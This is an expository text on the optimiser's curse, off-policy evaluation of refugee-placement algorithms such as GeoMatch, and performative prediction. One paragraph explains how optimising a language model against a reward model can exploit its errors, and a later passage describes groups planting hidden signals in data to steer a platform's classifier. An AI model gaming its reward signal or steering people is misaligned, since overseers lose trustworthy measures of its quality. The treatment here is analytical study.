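Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. In the simplest version, the true values of comparable options vary normally around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimate V has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the expected true value given the estimate is

$$\mathbb E[v\mid V]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

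The fraction is between 0 and 1, so the formula moves every estimate towards m, and it moves noisy estimates further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refugee's chance of work averages 30 per cent across towns, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an officer is comparing two towns.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on the estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
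| Town A, few past arrivals | 50% | 20 points | 100/500 = 0.2 | 34% |
| Town B, many past arrivals | 42% | 5 points | 100/125 = 0.8 | 39.6% |

Town B is the better choice, even though Town A has the higher raw estimate. If both estimates had the same standard error, shrinking wouldn't change their order, but it would still lower the predicted gain. That matters if the officer has to decide whether a move is worth making.

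If the assumptions are right, a planner who picks the option with the highest shrunken estimate is not disappointed on average. The formula already calculates each option's expected value given its estimate, and knowing which option ranked first adds no information.

These assumptions are difficult to choose, and Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get the probability distributions. In the example, if the true standard deviation among towns were 30 points instead of 10, the shrunken estimates would be 43.8 per cent for Town A and 41.7 per cent for Town B, and Town A would be the better choice after all. An organisation with records from many towns can estimate that spread, but somebody choosing among a few unusual projects has to guess it. Ben-Haim instead proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that can withstand the largest errors and still reach it, much as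 robust optimisation guards against a chosen range of outcomes.

### When a second sample repeats the error

Testing a decision on the data used to choose it gives a similar bias. The newspaper seller's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If the data cover only one past day, with a demand of 40, the solver orders 40 papers and calculates a cost of 80 francs, but the expected cost of that order on a new day is 260 francs.

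The usual solution is to choose the decision with one part of the data and test it on another. This leaves less data for choosing, so analysts often use cross-validation, which repeats the process with different splits. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, instead derive a formula for the bias and subtract it, without solving the problem again for every split. They tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, to choose how cautious a distributionally robust plan should be. Costs measured on the original data were too low, and those from five-fold cross-validation were too high because each plan used only four-fifths of the data. The corrected costs were close enough to the truth to identify the best level of caution.

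These methods work when the data show what every action would have cost, as demand records do for a newspaper seller. If the data show only the outcome of the action taken, the analyst needs a model to estimate the outcomes of the others. That model may make the same error on every sample.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, gives two examples of how this happens. In the first, the model has the wrong form. Put in terms of a drug, suppose the benefit rises steadily from 0 with no drug to 100 points at a dose of 99 milligrams, then falls to 0 at 100 milligrams. Researchers give an unlimited number of patients random doses between 0 and 100 milligrams and fit a straight line through zero. The line explains 96 per cent of the variation in benefit, and its typical error is about 6 points. Because the line keeps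 rising, a solver recommends 100 milligrams, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 points but the actual benefit is 0.

Measuring accuracy on new patients would not reveal this, because very few of them receive doses close to 100 milligrams. Sample splitting would not help either, since a second line fitted to different patients would be the same. A trust region would still permit the dose, because it lies within the range of the data. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. But a model with many features has many more combinations with little data, and a solver can find the ones where the forecast is too high.

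In their second example, the model could represent the truth, but the penalty for complexity prevents it. An invented version has two towns, Harbour and Hill, and Harbour has taken 99 per cent of past arrivals. Each person has a skill score x of either −1 or 1, and their chance of work is 50 + 20x per cent in either town, so the choice of town makes no difference.

The model has one coefficient for skill and another for the extra benefit of skill in Harbour. The correct values are 20 and 0. Ridge regression, a standard method, penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is 400 for these values and 200 if both are 10. Both pairs give the same predictions for Harbour, where nearly all the data come from, so the estimates end up close to 10 and 10. For a person with a score of −1, the model then predicts a 30 per cent chance of work in Harbour and 40 per cent on Hill, although the true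 chance is 30 per cent in both. The solver therefore sends everyone with a low score to Hill. If half of all arrivals have low scores, the model predicts 55 per cent employment, when the true rate is 50. A second model trained on new people with the same penalty would also predict 55.

The same effect appears when developers optimise a language model against a reward model, which is trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new answer. Suppose a program generates ten equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. If the prediction errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of half a point, the chosen answer's predicted rating is about 0.8 points too high on average. Training against a reward model searches far more widely and can produce kinds of answers that the raters rarely saw, for which the predicted ratings may be systematically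 too high. New ratings of ordinary answers would not reveal this error, so people have to rate the answers that the training produces.

### Estimating a policy's value from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would achieve from data gathered under an old one. There are three main methods. Let N be the number of past cases. Case i has features x<sub>i</sub>, received action Z<sub>i</sub> and had outcome Y<sub>i</sub>. The old policy chose that action with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and the new policy would choose π(x<sub>i</sub>). A model's forecast of the outcome for a case with features x under action z is h(x, z).

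Model-based evaluation averages the forecasts for the actions that the new policy would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac1N\sum_i h\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr).$$

Any error that led the solver to choose an action may also appear in this average.

Inverse probability weighting, or IPW, needs no forecasts. It uses only the cases in which the old policy happened to take the action that the new one would choose, and gives more weight to those in which that action was rare:

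$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1N\sum_{i:\,Z_i=\pi(x_i)}\frac{Y_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a lottery sent each of 100 refugees to a city with probability 0.8 or to a village with probability 0.2. Half of them had worked on farms. The village has since opened more places, and a new policy would send all the farm workers there and everybody else to the city.

| Group | Sent to | People | In work | Matches new policy | Weight |
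|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | City | 40 | 12 | No | 0 |
| Farm workers | Village | 10 | 5 | Yes | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Others | City | 40 | 16 | Yes | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Others | Village | 10 | 2 | No | 0 |

Under the lottery, 35 of the 100 found work. The IPW estimate for the new policy is (5 × 5 + 16 × 1.25)/100, or 45 per cent. The ten farm workers in the village can represent all 50 because chance decided who went there.

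The estimate is noisy, though. Its standard error is almost 9 percentage points, so the apparent gain of 10 points could easily be chance. If one fewer farm worker in the village had found work, the estimate would fall by 5 points, while one fewer job in the city would lower it by only 1.25 points. If the lottery had sent people to the village with a probability of 0.02, we would expect only one farm worker there, with a weight of 50, and the estimate would differ by 50 points depending on whether that person had a job.

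The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented IPW, starts from the forecasts and uses the matching cases to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_i\left[h\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)+\mathbf 1\{Z_i=\pi(x_i)\}\,\frac{Y_i-h(x_i,Z_i)}{p_i}\right].$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model predicts 60 per cent employment for farm workers in the village and 40 per cent for the others in the city. Model-based evaluation gives 50 per cent. The model predicted that six of the ten farm workers in the village would have jobs, but five did. That error of −1 has a weight of 5, so the correction is −5/100 and the estimate falls to 45 per cent. The predictions for the city were right and need no correction.

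With large samples, this estimator is correct if either the probabilities or the forecasts are correct, which explains its name. A good model also makes it less noisy than IPW, because the large weights multiply forecast errors instead of whole outcomes. Both methods need overlap between the old and new policies. They also need test cases that were not used to choose the new policy, or the optimiser's curse returns.

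### The dispute over refugee placement

In February 2026, Bastani and colleagues argued that much of the research on data-driven decisions relies on the weakest of these methods. They searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to choose decisions and reported an improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 used model-based evaluation. In 35 of those, the researchers judged the decisions with the same model that had produced them. The most common justification was the model's accuracy, which 25 papers cited. Nine papers gave confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

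They then tested the method on a simulation of refugee placement in the United States. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to place 1,000 more in 43 locations. Each person's chance of work was the average of one number for the person and one for the location, so all plans that fill the same places produce the same expected number of jobs. For example, suppose Ana's chance is 60 per cent in Harbour and 50 per cent in Valley, and Bashir's is 40 and 30. If one person goes to each location, the expected number of jobs is 0.9, whoever goes to Harbour.

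Model-based evaluation nevertheless showed gains of around 60 per cent with gradient boosting, the type of model used in the 2018 study that first proposed GeoMatch. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains. Evaluating the plans with models retrained on random resamples of the data, a check that Ahani and colleagues had used for Annie Moore, did not reliably remove the bias. IPW was right on average but too noisy to be of much use. If the 43 locations had been equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 people would have been in the place the new plan chose for them.

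The published gains for refugee placement ranged from 22 to 75 per cent, and all came from some form of model-based evaluation. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that this method can yield estimated gains of that size when there are no real gains, though they say it doesn't prove those placements ineffective.

The GeoMatch team had seen the criticism before publication and replied in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They went back to the records of Global Refuge, an American resettlement agency. The agency had placed refugees without ties in the country more or less at random with respect to their job prospects, so IPW and doubly robust estimates were possible. The team first evaluated the exact plans from the 2018 study. They then used a different type of model to make new plans for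 everyone the agency placed in 2016, and evaluated those too. In each dataset, about 34 per cent of the refugees had actually found work.

The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. "Known" probabilities are each location's share of past placements, while "estimated" ones also depend on the refugee's features. Pooling treats the smallest locations as one, to avoid very large weights. "One by one" plans place each case on arrival, without information about who comes next.

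| Plan and method | Model-based | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 plans, known | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 plans, known, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2018 plans, estimated | 13.2 | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1) |
| 2018 plans, estimated, pooled | 12.5 | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) |
| New plans, known | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
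| New plans, known, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| New plans, estimated | 8.4 | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) |
| One by one, known | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| One by one, known, pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |
| One by one, estimated | 6.8 | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) |

A variant of the doubly robust method replaces the probabilities with the share of people in each location who matched the plan. It gave estimated gains of 8.0 to 14.7 points, with all intervals above zero. Across the three methods, 6 of the 30 intervals include zero and one more starts at 0.0.

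Every estimate is positive, and the model-based figures are often lower than the others. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not cause the original gains. They suggest that their forecasts understated the benefit of a good match because the penalties in their models made locations look more alike than they were. In the Harbour and Hill example, a penalty instead created a difference that did not exist. The effect depends on the data and the model, so analysts cannot assume in advance that a penalty makes an estimate cautious.

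The new estimates make it unlikely that GeoMatch's gains in these data were entirely false, but they leave the size of those gains uncertain. For the 2018 plans with known probabilities, the doubly robust interval includes the original estimate of 13.2 points, half that estimate, and zero. The ten rows also provide less evidence than ten separate studies would, because they reuse many of the same people and the two datasets overlap by nine months. All the methods in the table also rely on the assumption that one refugee's placement does not affect another's chance of work.

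### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial measures a policy's value without forecasts or weights. Researchers assign cases to the new policy at random, which removes confounding, and compare average outcomes. They also choose the policy before seeing the results, so they cannot pick it because its estimate looks best. If an agency ran ten trials and adopted the policy with the largest measured effect, it would face the optimiser's curse again.

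The Swiss trial of GeoMatch was such a test. In May 2018 the Immigration Policy Lab (2018) announced that the trial would begin that autumn, but placements did not start until January 2020. According to Swissinfo, the trial was to place 1,000 people with the algorithm and an equal number at random. The algorithm's developers had predicted a rise in employment of up to 30 per cent. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), last updated in March 2024, quotes a statement in which Switzerland's justice minister, Beat Jans, still cited a prediction by ETH Zurich of a "significant increase".

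A trial of this size, with 1,000 people in each group, would clearly detect a 30 per cent relative rise in employment but could easily miss a 10 per cent rise. Suppose 22 per cent of the control group have a job, close to the share of time the actual control group spent in work over three years. The 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the groups is then roughly 3.6 percentage points, while a 30 per cent rise would be 6.6 points and a 10 per cent rise would be 2.2 points. The true margin is somewhat wider because members of a family go to the same place and often have similar prospects.

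Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reported in 2026 that the algorithm's placements improved employment. This is stronger evidence for the tool than the American estimates, because it comes from people whom officials actually placed using the algorithm's recommendations. The size of the gain in the United States is still uncertain, because the jobs, the data and the limits on placement are different there. The result is also an average over a period when the quality of the forecasts varied.

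The trial also shows only that GeoMatch did better than random placement, so a country whose officers already match people to places by judgement might gain less. Researchers can still use the control group's records to evaluate later versions of the tool with IPW, because each member's probability of being placed in each canton is known.

### When staff override the recommendation

Officers can override GeoMatch, so a trial of the tool measures the effect of giving them its recommendation, which may be much smaller than the effect of following it.

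Suppose the recommended town raises a person's chance of work by 10 percentage points. If officers follow 40 per cent of the recommendations and otherwise do what they would have done anyway, introducing the tool raises employment by only 4 points. An agency deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 4-point figure. Dividing it by 0.4 recovers the 10-point effect, but only for the kinds of cases in which officers followed the advice, and only if the advice affects people solely through where they live.

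It would be a mistake to compare people whose officers followed the recommendation with people whose officers did not. Officers might override a recommendation so that somebody can live near relatives, who might help that person find a job. The overridden cases would then do better even if the algorithm's advice was good for everyone else. This is confounding again, and it can arise inside a randomised trial because recommendations are randomly assigned but officers' decisions to follow them are not.

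Officers in the Swiss trial followed about 97 per cent of recommendations, so the two effects were almost the same. Compliance can be much lower in everyday practice. Switzerland's ordinary placement software proposes a canton for each asylum seeker to keep the distribution fair, without considering employment. *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden* (Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz, 2024), a study commissioned by the Swiss parliament's oversight body, examined 72,562 cases from March 2019 to June 2023, excluding people with the special protection status used for Ukrainians. Staff overrode the proposal in 57 per cent of cases, although the training material describes an override as always an exception. Later corrections by a central office brought the share changed to 62 per cent.

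Staff made many of these changes to account for facts that the software did not use. Births accounted for about 26 per cent of overrides and relatives already in Switzerland for another 22 per cent. The law requires officials to consider close family, but the algorithm was not designed to do this, so staff had to make the changes by hand. They changed the proposal in 80 per cent of cases involving families, compared with 44.5 per cent for single people. Other overrides concerned groups such as resettled refugees, for whom officials had chosen a canton separately.

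Some of the reasons for overrides are hard to check. Staff typed their own explanation for just over a quarter of overrides, and in about a third of those cases Herrmann and colleagues could not understand why the change was necessary. The share of people placed by an override or correction ranged from about 26 per cent in Thurgau to over 80 per cent in Fribourg, partly because asylum centres in different regions had different habits. Some moved people to the canton that the software proposed, while others overrode the proposal to match the canton where the person was already staying.

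The 97 per cent in the GeoMatch trial therefore may not carry over to routine use, where many cases have a destination that staff cannot change. Estimates from old records usually assume that staff follow every recommendation. With the ordinary Swiss software, staff did so in only 38 per cent of cases, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that so many changes clearly weakened its ability to even out the numbers among cantons. To find out whether overrides help or harm, an agency has to record the recommendation, the actual placement and the reason for any difference, and ideally decide at random in some cases whether staff may override.

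## How a deployed model changes the data it was trained on

A trial or an off-policy estimate measures how a policy performs among the people and in the market that produced the data. Once an organisation starts using a model, people and markets may respond to it, and data collected afterwards then differ from the data that trained it. Researchers call this performative prediction, after the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, such as an apology or a promise.

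### Three ways that use changes the data

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bank could address this by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate. Pricing and refugee placement also require this causal approach.

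People can also adapt to the rule. If a university's model uses the number of books at home to predict success, Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, families may buy books. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues assume that each applicant weighs a better score against the cost of changing. If the score adds θ points of risk for each unit of a feature x, the applicant chooses the new value x′ that minimises

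$$\theta x' + \frac{(x'-x)^2}{2\varepsilon}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x'=x-\varepsilon\theta,$$

where a larger ε means that change is cheaper. Suppose the score adds 2 points for every open credit line and ε is 0.5. Every applicant then closes one line, and every score falls by 2 points, although nobody has become a safer borrower. If everyone adapts equally, the bank can simply add the 2 points back. If only some applicants know the rule or can afford to change, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

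Finally, a forecast can fail because many people follow the same recommendation. If a navigation app directs thousands of drivers leaving a concert onto a country road because it predicts that road will be fastest, the road fills up. This can happen even if no driver is trying to manipulate the app.

### An old problem in economics

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey that shares the main title *Performative Prediction* with the earlier paper, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that a widely read economic forecast would change what businesses and consumers did, and so become wrong.

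In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can still come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote and R(ŷ) the share that results. If R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ, publishing a forecast of 50 per cent produces a result of 55 per cent, but publishing 60 per cent produces 60 per cent. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published. A share of the vote cannot be below 0 or above 1, so R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ is 0 and at most zero when ŷ is 1, and must therefore equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1.

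The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of policy models in 1976. These models estimated relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, from data gathered under past policies. Lucas argued that people base their expectations partly on policy, so a new policy can change the relationship the government relied on to choose it.

Machine learning adds complications because a model makes a separate prediction for each person, its use can change people's features as well as their outcomes, and it may be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody responds to its predictions.

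### Stable and optimal models

The theory describes the response with a distribution map D. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the model on a case z, its average loss on the data its own use produces is the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own use produces:

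$$\theta_{\text{PO}}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)],\qquad \theta_{\text{PS}}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate θ is evaluated on the data that deploying it would produce. A stable model only needs to have the lowest loss on the data produced by its own deployment, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

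A hypothetical firm illustrates the difference. It buys t units of advertising, each bringing in an average of z thousand francs. It buys the cheapest slots first, so the total cost is t²/2 thousand francs. The loss is cost minus income, or t²/2 − zt. Frequent advertising makes the brand familiar, so the mean return per unit rises with t and equals 10 + 0.25t thousand francs.

The firm doesn't know this. It measures the mean return, treats it as fixed and chooses the level with the lowest loss, which equals that mean. Then it measures the return again.

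| | Advertising t | Mean return per unit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First retraining | 10 | 12.5 | −75 |
| Second retraining | 12.5 | 13.125 | −85.9 |
| Third retraining | 13.125 | 13.28 | −88.2 |
| Stable point | 13.33 | 13.33 | −88.9 |
| Optimal point | 20 | 15 | −100 |

At the stable point, one more unit of advertising would cost about 13.33 and bring in 13.33, so the firm sees no reason to change. But the extra unit would also raise the return on each existing unit by 0.25, a total gain of another 3.33 that the firm cannot see in its data. If the firm started at 20 units instead, it would observe a mean return of 15, and after retraining it would cut advertising to 15 and then further towards 13.33.

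A firm can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new one and checking whether the new one does better. Optimality is much harder to test because it depends on the data that every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model.

### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point under three conditions.

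- **The loss is strongly convex in the parameters.** Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of change in θ, so it has one clear minimum.
- **The loss is smooth.** Changing a data point by one unit changes this slope by at most β. The original theorem also limits how fast the slope changes with θ.
- **The response is limited.** Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The theorem measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

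If εβ/γ is below 1, the distance to the stable point after k rounds satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert .$$

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd at any point. The slope of one loss is zero at its minimum, so the slope of the other there is at most βεd. Since that slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the other minimum is at most βεd/γ away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

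For the advertising firm, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. If ε were 1.2, the mean return would be 10 + 1.2t and retraining would give the sequence 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, ..., which grows without limit. In practice a budget would stop the growth, or the returns would level off.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met. If the loss is linear in θ, for example, its minimum is always at one end of the permitted range, and even a tiny response can make the model jump from one end to the other every round. Choosing between routes has a linear objective, so navigation recommendations may jump in this way.

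Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, when the loss is strongly convex, a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. If the firm can buy up to 30 units, L is 30 and the bound is 15, while the true gap is 6.67. With a stronger response, the bound may be uninformative. If the mean return were 10 + 0.6t, retraining would settle at 25 units with a loss of −312.5, but buying 100 units would give a loss of −2,000.

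### Using old data and mixing models

Suppose people tire of the advertisements, so that the mean return is 10 − 1.2t. If the firm starts with no advertising, it sees a return of 10 and advertises 10 units. The return then falls to −2, so the firm stops advertising. This cycle repeats for ever, although there is a stable point at about 4.55 units.

Averaging the returns from all past rounds fixes this. The levels are then 0, 10, 4, 4.4 and 4.48, and they approach 4.55. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone, and reports faster convergence in tests. Old data help here because the firm keeps overshooting. With a mean return of 10 + 1.2t, averaging would slow the growth but not stop it.

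Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose an app forecasts the probability θ that a road will be jammed. If θ is at most 0.5, drivers take the road and jam it, so the best forecast would have been 1. If θ is higher, they stay away and the road is clear, so the best forecast would have been 0. Retraining on the latest day's data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. Simon's argument does not apply because the drivers' response changes abruptly at θ = 0.5.

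Such jumps can occur wherever an organisation acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the Wisconsin dropout labels as an example, although the estimated effect of those labels was too imprecise to rule out zero. Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among the models from many rounds. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, provided the training method has no regret, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

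In the proof, each round's data come from the distribution that the current model produces. A method with no regret does almost as well on the combined data as any fixed model, which is what stability means for the mixture. Chance differences between the data and their distributions average out over time. Gradient descent has no regret for convex losses, so a common training method is enough.

Retraining the app on all past days gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which approach 0.5 because the road is jammed on half of the days. No fixed forecast would fit this record better than 0.5, so there is no reason to retrain it. The drivers are no better off, since they still all take the road on some days and all avoid it on others.

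Randomising also avoids a computational problem. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast general method.

### Looking for the best model

To find an optimal model instead of a stable one, a firm has to learn how its data respond to the model it deploys. It can do this by testing small changes. If the advertising firm tries 13 units and then 14, its loss falls from −87.75 to −91, so it should keep increasing the number of units. Each test is a real deployment and has costs. Small steps are sure to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is convex, and it may not be, even when the ordinary loss is convex.

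Another approach is to estimate first how the data respond to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) assumes that the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters, measures the shift by experiment and then minimises the resulting formula for the loss. If the advertising firm sees a mean return of 10 at zero units and 12 at 8 units, it calculates a slope of 0.25 and chooses 20 units. This reaches the optimum in one step if the response is a straight line. But if the return stops rising at 16 units, where it is 14, the loss at 20 units is only −80, and the firm would have done better by retraining.

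A firm can make do with less knowledge by searching more widely. Suppose it knows only that one more unit of advertising changes the mean return by at most 0.25. It has tried 10 units and seen a return of 12.5 and a loss of −75. At 2 units, the return could be at most 12.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 14.5, so the loss could be no lower than 2 − 2 × 14.5 = −27. This is worse than −75, so the firm can rule out 2 units without trying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses limits like this to choose which model to try next. The method needs far more trials as the number of parameters grows, so a rough formula for the response can work better when data are scarce.

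Past records can sometimes replace new experiments if they include the organisation's predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an analyst can separate the effect of a prediction from that of the features if the predictions were suitably randomised, if they took only discrete values such as "high risk" and "low risk", or if the prediction rule was complex enough compared with the true pattern in the outcomes. This separation is not guaranteed in general if each prediction was an exact, continuous function of the features.

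Response formulas based on individual behaviour also depend on assumptions about people. Economists often assume that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that under this assumption, a stable model can exist when everyone responds but disappear if even a small share of people do not. The optimal rules under this assumption also tend to make people put a lot of effort into qualifying.

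*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) proves that learning a good classifier using only data from before deployment is possible if the data respond to the classifier in certain known ways, but impossible if the response could be anything. One of its examples is an app that labels roads as busy or clear. Suppose a "busy" label halves the chance of a jam, and a "clear" label turns a chance of p into 0.9p + 0.1. A road that would be jammed 60 per cent of the time with no label is then jammed 30 per cent of the time if labelled busy, and 64 per cent if labelled clear. The "busy" label would be wrong 70 per cent of the time and the "clear" label 64 per cent, so minimising the performative risk (the error rate once the label has had its effect) means labelling the road clear. This makes jams more common than with no label, although the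 "busy" label would have halved them.

### Learning and steering

A model can therefore reduce its loss in two ways. It can learn to predict people as they are, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with an identity. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\varphi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]-\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\varphi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{steering}}.$$

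If the advertising firm moves from 13.33 to 20 units, its loss on the current data rises from −88.9 to −66.7. The change in customers' behaviour then lowers the loss by 33.3, to −100, so the whole improvement comes from steering customers.

Steering can also make people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, an example adapted here to a video platform with invented numbers. Half of the viewers are fans of a genre and would watch a new video 70 per cent of the time, while the other half would watch it 30 per cent of the time. The platform promotes videos according to its forecasts, so viewing rises or falls by 0.2 percentage points for each point that a forecast is above or below 50 per cent.

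| | Forecast for fans | Fans who watch | Forecast for others | Others who watch | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts match the outcomes exactly, while the optimal model's are 6 or 7 points too extreme. The optimal model still has the lower loss because its forecasts lead fans to watch more and others to watch less, which makes each group's choices easier to predict. A search for the lowest performative risk will find this model even if nobody at the platform intends this effect. Human forecasters who can influence the outcome face similar incentives.

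### Measuring the power to steer

How far a firm can steer people depends on its reach. A navigation app with ten users has no effect on traffic. *Performative Power* (2022) turns this into a measure. Let U be the people who use a platform, F the set of changes that the platform could make, z(u) the present data for person u, and z<sub>f</sub>(u) what the data would be after change f. Performative power is the largest average change that the platform could cause:

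$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac1{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\bigr].$$

The function dist measures how different two outcomes are, and the investigator chooses it to suit the question. By measuring the effect of any one change, the investigator can find a lower limit on the firm's power, P, without knowing why people respond. A firm whose power is zero can only learn from data, much as a small company has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model, competition between two firms with identical services is enough to reduce the power of both to zero.

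The 2022 paper took its first estimate from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of about 21 per cent over the second slot's usual rate.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, then ran their own experiment on ordinary search results. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random before they saw them. The extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google. When it swapped the first two results, the share of clicks on Google's top result fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving that result down two places more than halved its clicks. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing adverts and boxes together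 reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

On average, whichever result came first got the most clicks. Judged only by the clicks it produced, each of these orders would look right, so all of them are close to performatively stable. Google's own order appeared to be better, since its top choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so this sample may not represent all users. However, the European Commission had reported a similar-sized effect for a move of two places in Britain, in the case where it fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service. The experiment also measured only immediate clicks. If a search engine ranked results poorly for months, some users might notice and leave.

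Users can steer a platform too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result about groups who plant a signal in their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, together with the label they want the platform to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the data, and the signal appears in a share ξ of ordinary data, the platform's model gives the desired label to items with the signal at least

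$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

of the time. With 1 per cent of the data and a signal found in only one ordinary item in 10,000, this is about 99 per cent. The calculation assumes that the platform learns the best possible classifier from these data, but weaker versions hold without that assumption.

### Delays, competitors and outside changes

The basic theory assumes that people respond immediately, that their response depends only on the current model, and that a single organisation makes the predictions, but any of these assumptions can fail.

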